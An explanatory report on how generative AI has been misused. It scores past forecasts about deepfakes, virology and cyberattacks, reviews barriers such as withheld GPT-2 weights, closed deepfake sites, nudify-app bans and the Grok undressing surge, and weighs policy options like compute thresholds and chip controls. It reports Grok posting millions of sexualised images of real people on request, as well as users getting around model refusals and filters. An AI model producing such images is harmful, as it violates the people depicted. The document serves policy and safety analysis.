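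- **Voice impersonation.** Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to use synthetic speech to impersonate people. In 2019, scammers used a fake recording of a chief executive's voice to take hundreds of thousands of dollars from a British energy company, according to *Deepfakes Go Mainstream*.
- **Fake videos of leaders.** They imagined highly realistic videos of leaders making inflammatory comments. The Ukrainian video came within five years but was far from realistic.
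- **Impersonation on video calls.** They thought a chatbot might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. Fraudsters now use live face swaps, but in the known cases a person still does the talking. The seller described earlier began receiving payments in October 2023, eight months after the five years ended.
- **Robot attacks.** In one story, a cleaning robot recognises a minister's face and sets off a bomb. No publicly known attack resembles it.

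Brundage and colleagues also cited a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. They knew of no documented case at the time, but pointed out that an attack often leaves no sign of whether a person or an AI system did the work. The forecast may therefore have been right without anyone being able to prove it.

Face-swapped pornography spread while they were writing. They discussed it mainly as an early sign that people might stop trusting video, and said little about the women in the videos. When Deeptrace audited deepfake videos online in 2019, nearly all of them were pornographic.

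### When AI would match expert virologists

Forecasts about biology are better evidence than famous predictions, because researchers asked a group of people the same questions and recorded every answer before the outcome was known. For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities.

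The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model reached that level in April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs Are Expert Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the same test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

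Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a 1.5% risk. But after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry and colleagues asked a different group of 77 people about 2028, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. The question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should have raised the estimate slightly. Perhaps the second group thought the test revealed less about real laboratory work than the first group had assumed. People may also find it easier to call an ability alarming when it seems years away than to raise their estimates once it arrives.

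Events in 2028 will not settle which estimate was better. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one, so it would be very weak evidence for the lower estimate. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 consecutive years without an epidemic to shift the odds between the two estimates tenfold.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers using historical cases as well as expert opinion. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped with planning and enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Both studies depend on judgements about events with almost no precedent, so their agreement is only weak support for these numbers.

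The institute's experts were more optimistic about safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if two sets of measures were also in place. The first was a requirement to keep frontier models' weights closed, along with protection against users who try to get around the models' refusals. The second would legally require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't apply if developers keep releasing capable open-weight models.

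### Predicting the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues also collected forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial before the results were in. Their 77 forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These were their median forecasts of how many beginners would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
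|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for people with language models was clearly too high. At the predicted success rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 people in that group would have completed the tasks, but only four did. The 12% forecast for the other group would have meant nine successes, and there were five, a smaller miss that could be partly chance. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, had also expected too many successes when they planned its size.

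The forecasters were less clearly wrong about uplift. Their median forecasts imply that language models would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial was too small to rule that out. The virologists overestimated the success rates of both trial groups the most, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain.

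After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants discussed the risks without such a result. Superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01% and biology risk experts put it at 1%, and the two groups moved further apart during the tournament. Only seven experts finished it, so this comparison is weak, but it suggests that seeing the same experimental result can reduce disagreement more than discussion does.

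The forecasters also predicted that 11% of beginners with AI would complete the tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2030. In a group of 77, that is about eight people instead of four, a difference that chance could easily produce. Confirming the forecast would take a much larger trial.

### A forecast that 2027 could test

Forecasts about open-weight models are easier to check. If the best open-weight models stay five to seven months behind the frontier at cyberattacks, at least one should be able to take over AISI's Zero Energy network by about mid-2027, half a year after the first closed models did. Several full takeovers by an open-weight model, under the same conditions and with a similar budget, would confirm this forecast. If no open-weight model has succeeded by the end of 2027, the lag will have grown to more than a year.

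A similar forecast for biology should rest on laboratory trials as well as written questions. If an open-weight model matched today's frontier models on the virology test, that would confirm that the knowledge had spread. To show that the model's users could apply that knowledge, researchers would have to give it to beginners in a laboratory and compare them with a group using a closed model.

### Do the errors form a pattern?

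| Forecast | Deadline or expected value | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political deepfake passes two million views | End of 2018 | No known case | Too soon |
| No significant deepfakes in 2020 elections | November 2020 | None known | Correct |
| Undetectable deepfakes | September 2020 at the latest | Public tools still flawed in 2026 | Too soon |
| AI matches top virologists on a test | After 2030 | April 2025 | At least five years too late |
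| Beginners with AI complete laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |

This record only partly supports the idea that experts expect capabilities too late and catastrophes too soon. The virology forecast put the capability far too late, and within months AISI had to raise its estimate of progress in cyberattacks, but Li expected a capability too soon. Nobody can yet score the epidemic forecasts, and a failed bet about a popular video is weak evidence about forecasts of catastrophe.

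A different distinction, between test scores and actual misuse, fits the errors somewhat better. Forecasters expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did and misuse to spread faster than it did. A single new model can raise a test score overnight, but misuse also requires someone to choose AI over an easier method and complete every other step. The 1996 forecast about codebreaking was nearly right, probably because it depended on little except the price of computing.

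Some forecasters also misjudged which misuse would dominate. A political deepfake has to persuade many voters, and it competes with lies that are easier to produce. A fraudster needs to convince only one person, and sexual images do harm without convincing anyone, so both misuses could spread while the tools were still poor. Sexual deepfakes were also already common in 2018, so predicting them took little foresight.

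These conclusions rest on five scored forecasts, three of them about deepfakes between 2018 and 2020. Even if errors were equally likely in either direction, three wrong forecasts would all err the same way a quarter of the time. Famous predictions are also unrepresentative. Reporters write about bold ones, and they recalled Hwang's bet in 2024 because it had held up. Hardly anyone checks a dull forecast, such as one that face swaps would get cheaper.

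Selection affects the biology study too. The virology test was one of 13 AI abilities that the Forecasting Research Institute asked about, and the institute highlighted it because AI had already reached it. The institute thought AI had probably reached one more. Participants expected most of these abilities between 2030 and 2040, so it will take years to learn whether they underestimated AI progress in general or only on the abilities that came first.

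## What happened when barriers were raised or removed

Since 2018, companies and governments have raised or removed many barriers to generative misuse. Comparing what people did before and after each change gives a rough idea of how much the barrier mattered. But publicity, new laws and better tools often arrived at the same time, and few researchers had measured misuse beforehand.

### Keeping a model's weights private

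In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. It then released larger versions in stages, including one with 774 million weights on August 20. In November it released the full model, which has 1.5 billion weights.

By then anyone could download a copy. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced their own version of the full-sized model in *OpenGPT-2*, and published its weights and a web page for generating text with it. Two master's students with no experience of language models had done much of the work. The encyclopedia article *GPT-2* puts the cost of the cloud computing at about $50,000, slightly more than Karpathy's estimate for the original. The compute barrier had therefore hardly changed in six months. The skill barrier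 was low from the start, because OpenAI had described its methods in earlier papers and the underlying software was free.

The delay might have been shorter if Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had published his copy of GPT-2 in July 2019 as planned. He decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either the staged release had helped or few people had wanted to misuse GPT-2.

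Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. *GPT2, Five Years On* quotes him arguing that more people, including some linked to governments, should track how fast particular capabilities advance.

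In April 2026, Anthropic similarly offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to find and repair software weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it on AISI's first simulated network, and in November the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the later Claude Mythos 5 on three others. An open-weight model of roughly the same ability therefore arrived about seven months after Mythos Preview.

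That delay is only a month longer than GPT-2's, although training a model like K3.1 Pro must have cost far more than $50,000. The high cost of training gave Anthropic little extra time because well-funded competitors were already building similar models. The 2026 delay was probably more useful than GPT-2's because defenders could work with the restricted model. Its value depends on how many weaknesses they fixed before an open-weight model could also find them.

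### Withdrawing a tool that people already have

The developer of DeepNude, an early undressing program for desktop computers, launched it in June 2019 and withdrew it within days, after press coverage caused an outcry. People who had already downloaded the program repackaged it and shared it through code repositories and file-sharing sites, so the withdrawal stopped only people who would not look for a copy. Ajder and colleagues reported in their 2019 audit that the developer sold DeepNude to an anonymous buyer that July for $30,000.

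In May 2022, Google banned the training of deepfakes on Colab, a service that lets people use GPUs through a web browser, partly for free. The ban raised the compute barrier for anyone without a good graphics card, but nobody seems to have counted deepfakes before and after it. A year and a half later, Han and colleagues found that forum members without suitable cards were using cloud services, so some people had evidently found another supplier or were getting around the rule.

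When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, equal to about 15% of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Civitai had held in December 2024. Many of the others may no longer be publicly available, although some may have moved to other sites, and people who had downloaded a model could keep using it. By the time of the ban, casual misusers no longer needed such models. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* reports that AI Forensics tested the nine leading image editors on Hugging Face, and that seven of them undressed a woman in a photo when given a simple six-word request.

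### Closing a community's website

MrDeepFakes, the site whose market Han and colleagues later studied, opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February 2018. It closed on May 5, 2025, when a company withdrew an essential service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* whether the closure reduced deepfake pornography or moved it elsewhere.

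A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. The two events were too close together to separate their effects, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated them as one. They counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025.

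The estimate of what would have happened otherwise is based on other pornographic sections of the same sites. For each section with deepfakes, it uses a weighted average of the other sections, with weights chosen so that the average closely followed that section's activity before the two events. It keeps the same weights for the weeks afterwards. The table gives the average difference between actual activity and this estimate. A newly active contributor is someone who had posted nothing for two months.

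| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | 17 | |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | |
| Message board for requests | 3,294 | |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the law and the closure had affected it instead. The changes on Site A, in Site B's "AI-generated" section and on the message board stood out more than those in any comparison section. The two smaller changes on Site B could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the message board, 86% asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

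These results are good evidence that activity on the three sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increases. On Site A the rise began in March, before either event, perhaps because a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act fell that month. The message board had been offline for 11 days in April. AI tools were also improving, which would raise the number of AI-generated posts but not the number in the comparison sections. The "AI-generated" pictures on Site B also don't have to depict real people.

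Displacement can't easily explain all of the growth either. An extra 111 contributors a week for 23 weeks is about 2,550, more than the 1,880 people Han and colleagues found posting videos on MrDeepFakes in 2023. That total may include some people twice because they returned after a quiet spell, and MrDeepFakes may have grown after 2023, but Site A was probably attracting newcomers as well as former MrDeepFakes members.

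Losing a supplier can close a site quickly, but not every site depends on one company. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai accepted cryptocurrency payments after its card processor withdrew.

### Suing and banning undressing apps

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024, and within about a year ten of them were offline or closed to Californians. Meta sued a company that had advertised undressing tools on its platforms, but AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that researchers still found the problem "rife" afterwards.

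Traffic to the largest undressing sites did not fall. Indicator found that ten of them received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. In October 2026 the top sites received more than 38 million. The two lists of sites may differ, so the increase does not measure growth at any one service, but it is hard to reconcile with a shrinking market.

ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that 52% of traffic to the ten largest undressing sites came from people who went straight to the address, and 25% from unpaid search results. Removing the sites from search engines would therefore directly affect at most a quarter of visits, though it might keep more newcomers away. ISD also found that 163 undressing sites were accessible from Britain in April 2026, only two of which checked whether visitors were adults.

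Apple acted twice in 2026 against AI apps that can digitally undress people. Pal (2026) reports in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that it removed several in July after a legal complaint. Rechsteiner (2026) explains in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* that Apple changed its developer rules in October, and apps must now actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent. Developers who hide a feature for making such images until Apple has approved the app can lose their accounts.

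Apple said in its announcement that its rules already prohibited these apps, so the change mainly increased the penalties. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, argues that Apple's reviewers can catch hidden features only after approval. The network of disguised apps described earlier at times published dozens of apps a week, according to a WIRED investigation that Tsai quotes. An operator working at that speed can replace a removed app quickly. Counting working apps with the same searches before and after October would test whether the heavier penalties helped.

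The European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

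*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. Mantzarlis and a fellow researcher, Benjamin Shultz, uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to all ten. None of the sites rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. Because the woman was not real, the test could not show whether the sites would refuse a photo of a real person, as the law requires. The only visible safeguards were warnings and boxes where users confirmed that they had consent.

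An audit on the first day of the EU's ban on nudifier apps shows how few operators had complied in advance, but it can't show whether enforcement will work. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), a summary of WIRED's report on the audit, reports that eight of the ten audited sites operate from outside the EU and that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had yet to appoint an enforcer. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. To judge enforcement, researchers could later compare EU visits with visits from elsewhere, if they account for people who disguise their location.

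### Grok makes undressing a public activity

The clearest case of a falling barrier is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which gained the ability to edit photos in December 2025. On X, the social network that xAI also owns, users can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok's account to change it, and Grok posts the result publicly. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress women rose sharply.

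*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counts the images that Grok posted in the nine days before and after Musk's post. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) covers the shift to tighter rules in mid-January, and *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) measures what remained in February and March.

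| Period | Images posted on X | Share that was sexualised |
|---|---|---|
| December 22–30 | 311,762 | |
| December 25–January 1 | | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| December 31–January 8 | Over 4.4 million | At least 41% (women only) |
| January 13–14 | | Under 10% showed people in minimal clothing |
| February 19–March 27 | | About 3% met a stricter definition |

The number of images rose 14-fold. Estimates of the sexualised share during the surge vary with the definition. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 65% of a random sample as sexualised, which implies about three million images. It counted images of men, women and children, including people in swimwear. TechSpot reported one researcher's estimate of 85%. These figures don't measure how many of the people depicted had objected or consented.

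X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users on January 8 or 9, depending on the source. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the restriction. If no unverified users had subscribed, the restriction alone would have cut the number of images by 78%. A week later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

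Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 conversations from after both changes in which Grok made an image. In 1,526 of them (3.05%), a user asked for and received a sexualised image of a real person. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users said they were the person pictured. Even if Grok were still making images at January's pace, 3% would be about 15,000 a day, compared with at least 200,000 sexualised images of women a day during the surge.

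That comparison probably exaggerates the fall, because Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, while the January estimates counted pictures by their appearance. Fontana and colleagues also have no figures from before the restrictions. The fall within AI Forensics' data, from about half to under a tenth, is more reliable because one group produced both figures. But the paywall's separate effect is unknown, because the paywall, the new filters and the threat of prosecution arrived within days of one another. France and Britain had also opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

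Some of the activity may have moved to places that researchers can't see. The restrictions on Grok's X account did not cover its separate app and website, where users could make more explicit images in private. Euronews (2026) reported that Grok was still making such images after the January 14 announcement. By June, researchers saw fewer undressing images on X (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*), but WIRED had found dozens of explicit fakes of well-known women on Grok's website. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that the company had not shown that its new safeguards worked.

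### Why use surged when free tools already existed

By January 2026, undressing apps had been available for years, some with free trials. Fontana and colleagues point out that users of these apps had to find a tool, obtain a photo of the victim, make the fake and publish it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with one reply under the victim's photo. Each step had been easy for a determined person, but having to take all four apparently deterred many others.

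Convenience can't fully explain the surge, though. Grok could already edit photos on December 30, and probably about half of its images showed people in minimal clothing even before the surge. The number of images rose sharply only after Musk's post. Millions of people learned what Grok could do from the publicity, and each image posted publicly showed the feature to more of them. Seeing the site's owner treat it as a joke may also have made users less afraid of punishment. Grok therefore made the images easier to produce and increased demand for them at the same time, and no available data separate the two effects.

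After the restrictions, a small group accounted for much of the remaining abuse on X. Fontana and colleagues found that 170 repeat requesters, a fifth of the 839 users involved, were responsible for 56% of cases, and the nine most active for 20%. This would be expected if a fee and a filter drove away casual users and left the persistent ones, although nobody has published the same breakdown for early January.

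### How quickly substitutes appeared

| What people lost | Substitute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's forum, 2018 | A dedicated site | 1 week |
| DeepNude, 2019 | Shared copies | Days |
| Full GPT-2 weights, 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | 6 months |
| MrDeepFakes, 2025 | Existing forums | None |
| Free image editing on X, 2026 | Grok's app and website, undressing apps | None |
| Open access to Mythos Preview, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 7 months |

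How long a barrier delayed misuse depended mainly on whether a finished substitute already existed. People can copy a program or move a forum within days, but training a new model takes months. Withholding a model before anyone outside the developer has it therefore delays misuse far longer than withdrawing a tool after release.

Misuse can fall even when substitutes are immediately available, as it did with Grok. Most people who used Grok to undress someone in January had probably not been using the older tools, so many are unlikely to have looked for one afterwards. Others may have acquired a habit. Visits to the leading undressing sites were almost four times as high in October 2026 as a year earlier, and some of the new visitors may have started with Grok. Better tools and heavy advertising could also explain the increase.

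The members of deepfake forums responded differently, because they already knew what they wanted and where else to find it. When one site closed, they had to do little more than register at another. Small obstacles therefore seem to work best against casual misusers, when they would first come across a tool. No study has followed the same people from a restricted service to its substitutes, so the share who give up is unknown.

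## Whether safety strategies can rest on these barriers

People may rely on a barrier to stop a misuse permanently, to delay it until a defence is ready, or only to deter casual misusers. Requiring a little extra effort can deter many casual misusers, as the restrictions on Grok appear to have done. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to build a defence. A barrier can stop a misuse permanently only if cheaper computing doesn't erode it. Much of the disagreement about restricting AI arises because people expect different things from the same measure.

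### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for denying dangerous AI to malicious actors. It compares AI chips to enriched uranium. Governments have kept most terrorists from obtaining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by controlling the materials, and the paper proposes controlling the inputs and outputs of AI in the same way.

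Under the plan, licences and inspections would track every high-end chip. Developers would protect model weights against terrorist groups and disloyal employees, though not against a rival superpower. Countries would agree not to publish the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Companies that offer AI to the public would filter requests, and would check the identity of users such as virologists before giving them sensitive help. The plan assumes each layer will have gaps and relies on the others to cover them.

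Their case rests on chips being physical objects, which are harder to copy than files. Few companies can make advanced chips, and most of the chips sit in large data centres. The amount of computing used in training also predicts a model's performance, with a correlation above 95% in studies the paper cites. A group without chips should therefore be unable to train a powerful model.

That correlation shows that more computing makes a better model, but not that a given ability will always need the same amount. Toner bases her reply on this distinction. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium, at a lower enrichment, every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

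The proposed limit on virology models shows how quickly this can happen. OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on a written test in April 2025, a month after the paper appeared. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so some open-weight models have probably reached that score by now. A test score is a poor measure of what a beginner could do in a laboratory, but a treaty would probably have to rely on tests like this.

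Toner reads the paper as calling for indefinite denial. She finds that other advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, often want only to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders have time to adapt, which is close to her own view.

### Using the delay

Toner would use the adaptation buffer to strengthen defences. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, putting the newest models into defensive software before attackers have equivalent models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccines that work against many strains, and better disease monitoring.

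Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back open versions of a new capability for some months or years, so that the buffer ends later. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, so that defenders can start earlier. Toner supports limited restrictions to delay open versions, so she and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree less about what to do next year than about what restrictions can achieve over ten years.

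She also admits that the plan could fail if several threats arrive within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

Governments can also waste the time a buffer gives them, even when the harm is already occurring. The undressing program DeepNude appeared in June 2019, but the American law against publishing such images came only in 2025 and the European Union's ban in December 2026. By then the leading undressing sites were receiving tens of millions of visits a month.

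### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, want the main defences to be outside the model. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Only the sender knows whether a persuasive email is for marketing or phishing. A model that writes such emails will help some criminals, but one that refuses fails honest users. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

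Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found far more weaknesses than a person could, and anyone can download one. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that fuzzers mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than outsiders do. They call nonproliferation brittle because one leaked model or one cheaper training method could defeat it, leaving a society that had prepared no other defenses exposed.

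Bernardi and colleagues sort such defences by when they act. Avoidance makes the harmful act harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. If criminals use AI to attack a power grid, for example, better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute across borders could deter them, AI-assisted security could block them, and spare equipment could restore power. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also adapt, for instance by preparing for floods. Adaptation receives about 27% of climate finance, and they want AI policy to fund adaptation alongside restrictions.

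Resilience works less well when defences are slow or hardly exist. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes perfect resilience to pathogens as costly, slow and nearly impossible. A pupil cannot install a filter that stops a classmate from making a fake nude of her, and removing the picture later undoes only part of the harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the American government is bad at building resilience. Doing so takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while one official can order a company to withhold a model. A strategy that relies on resilience therefore depends on the government doing something it has mostly failed to do so far. *Beyond the Binary* cautiously concludes that preparation should "reinforce, not replace" the governance of open models.

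### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on AI capabilities are justified in some cases. The case is strongest when later defences are too weak, the possible harm is large, and the restriction can single out misuse. They combine the last two considerations in a formula, which simplifies to:

(harm from misuse / value of legitimate use) × (share of misuse stopped / share of legitimate use lost)

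If the result is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the benefit it removes, before counting the cost of enforcement. Suppose the legitimate uses of a drug-design program are worth ten times the harm from its misuse. An approval process that stops half of the misuse and loses 1% of the legitimate use scores 1/10 × 50/1, or 5. Suppose the same tenfold ratio applies to a text generator, and a filter blocks half of the phishing emails but also a fifth of the legitimate ones. The filter scores 1/10 × 50/20, or 0.25, so it does more harm than good.

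A restriction should be judged by the harm it would prevent, which depends on what people could do without the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step test of how much risk open-weight models add. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that would exist without open models, describes the defences that would exist without them, gives evidence of added risk, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked had left out or only partly completed some steps. None of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger, though that doesn't make the studies wrong.

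Kapoor and colleagues applied their own test and judged that open models added little risk in the search for software weaknesses, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They found considerable added risk for fake sexual images, because people could adapt open generators to depict a particular person and easily get around any built-in limits.

The first of these judgements may be out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that GLM-5.3's successful attacks on Firefox in 2026 started from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker with an open-weight model could use such a fix to build an attack for about $1,000. The Firefox attacks were a test, not a crime, but they may weaken the assumption behind Kapoor and colleagues' low rating, which was that defenders would keep their advantage as models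 improved.

### Training-compute thresholds

Several laws use how much computing a model's training took to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, California, New York and Illinois also have laws on the most capable models. California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest rules cover only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's original law also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, but amendments in March 2026 ended that coverage.

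A compute threshold meant to track the most advanced models has to rise over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate that about 30 public models had used more than 10²⁵ calculations in training by April 2025, while only two had used more than 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶.

A compute threshold meant to cover a fixed capability has to fall over time. If the computing needed drops sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ calculations will take 10²⁵ after 15 months and 10²⁴ after about two and a half years. The American limit on supercomputer exports had the same problem, but officials raised it until it no longer restricted the machines a weapons designer needed.

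Developers can also move computing from training to use. In an example from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more computing than usual to answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing thresholds and found none that based a duty on computing during use. Regulators also cannot independently check the totals developers report.

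Lawmakers can update the thresholds, but the EU's law contains no formula for doing so automatically. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* warns that any fixed threshold will eventually cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both, and that lawmakers tend to leave out an update mechanism unless somebody presses for one. The law firm Cravath (2026) doubts that definitions based on compute can last.

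*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) defends thresholds for a more modest purpose, as a filter that spares small companies and academics and helps regulators choose which models to examine more closely. Thresholds suit that purpose fairly well because the developers who spend the most usually reach a dangerous capability first. Examining their models more closely can show defenders when the adaptation buffer has begun, but it does not stop someone who downloads a smaller model two years later.

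### Chip controls

Hendrycks and colleagues propose adding technical controls on the chips themselves to export licences. A chip could estimate its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down in an unauthorised country. It could also need regular permission to keep running. They expect these controls to reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not to eliminate smuggling.

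Toner calls export controls useless against someone who stacks eight GPUs in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

Controls on large clusters can still affect small misusers, because most of them depend on models that well-funded developers have trained. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, some of which have used advanced American chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access to such chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs,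 distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

If that happened, the next Kimi model would come out about six months later. The estimate may be too high, since Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look damaging. Another company could also publish a comparable model in the meantime. The rule also can't bring back chips that have already left the country, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins see as a reason to decide early where chips may go.

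### Withheld weights and early access

Keeping weights private gave defenders about seven months after Mythos Preview. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks might have been enough for some defenders. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used the restricted model to find weaknesses in their own products and could fix the code themselves.

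Other defenders are slower. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack security staff. Even if Mozilla repairs a weakness in a day, a hospital's computers remain vulnerable until someone installs the update. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking tools from criminals.

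The US government added its own stage in early June 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with it before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) puts the period at up to 30 days. Less than two weeks after the order, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions around the end of the month. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice. Thirty days is enough time to test a model and warn software companies, but developing a vaccine takes far longer.

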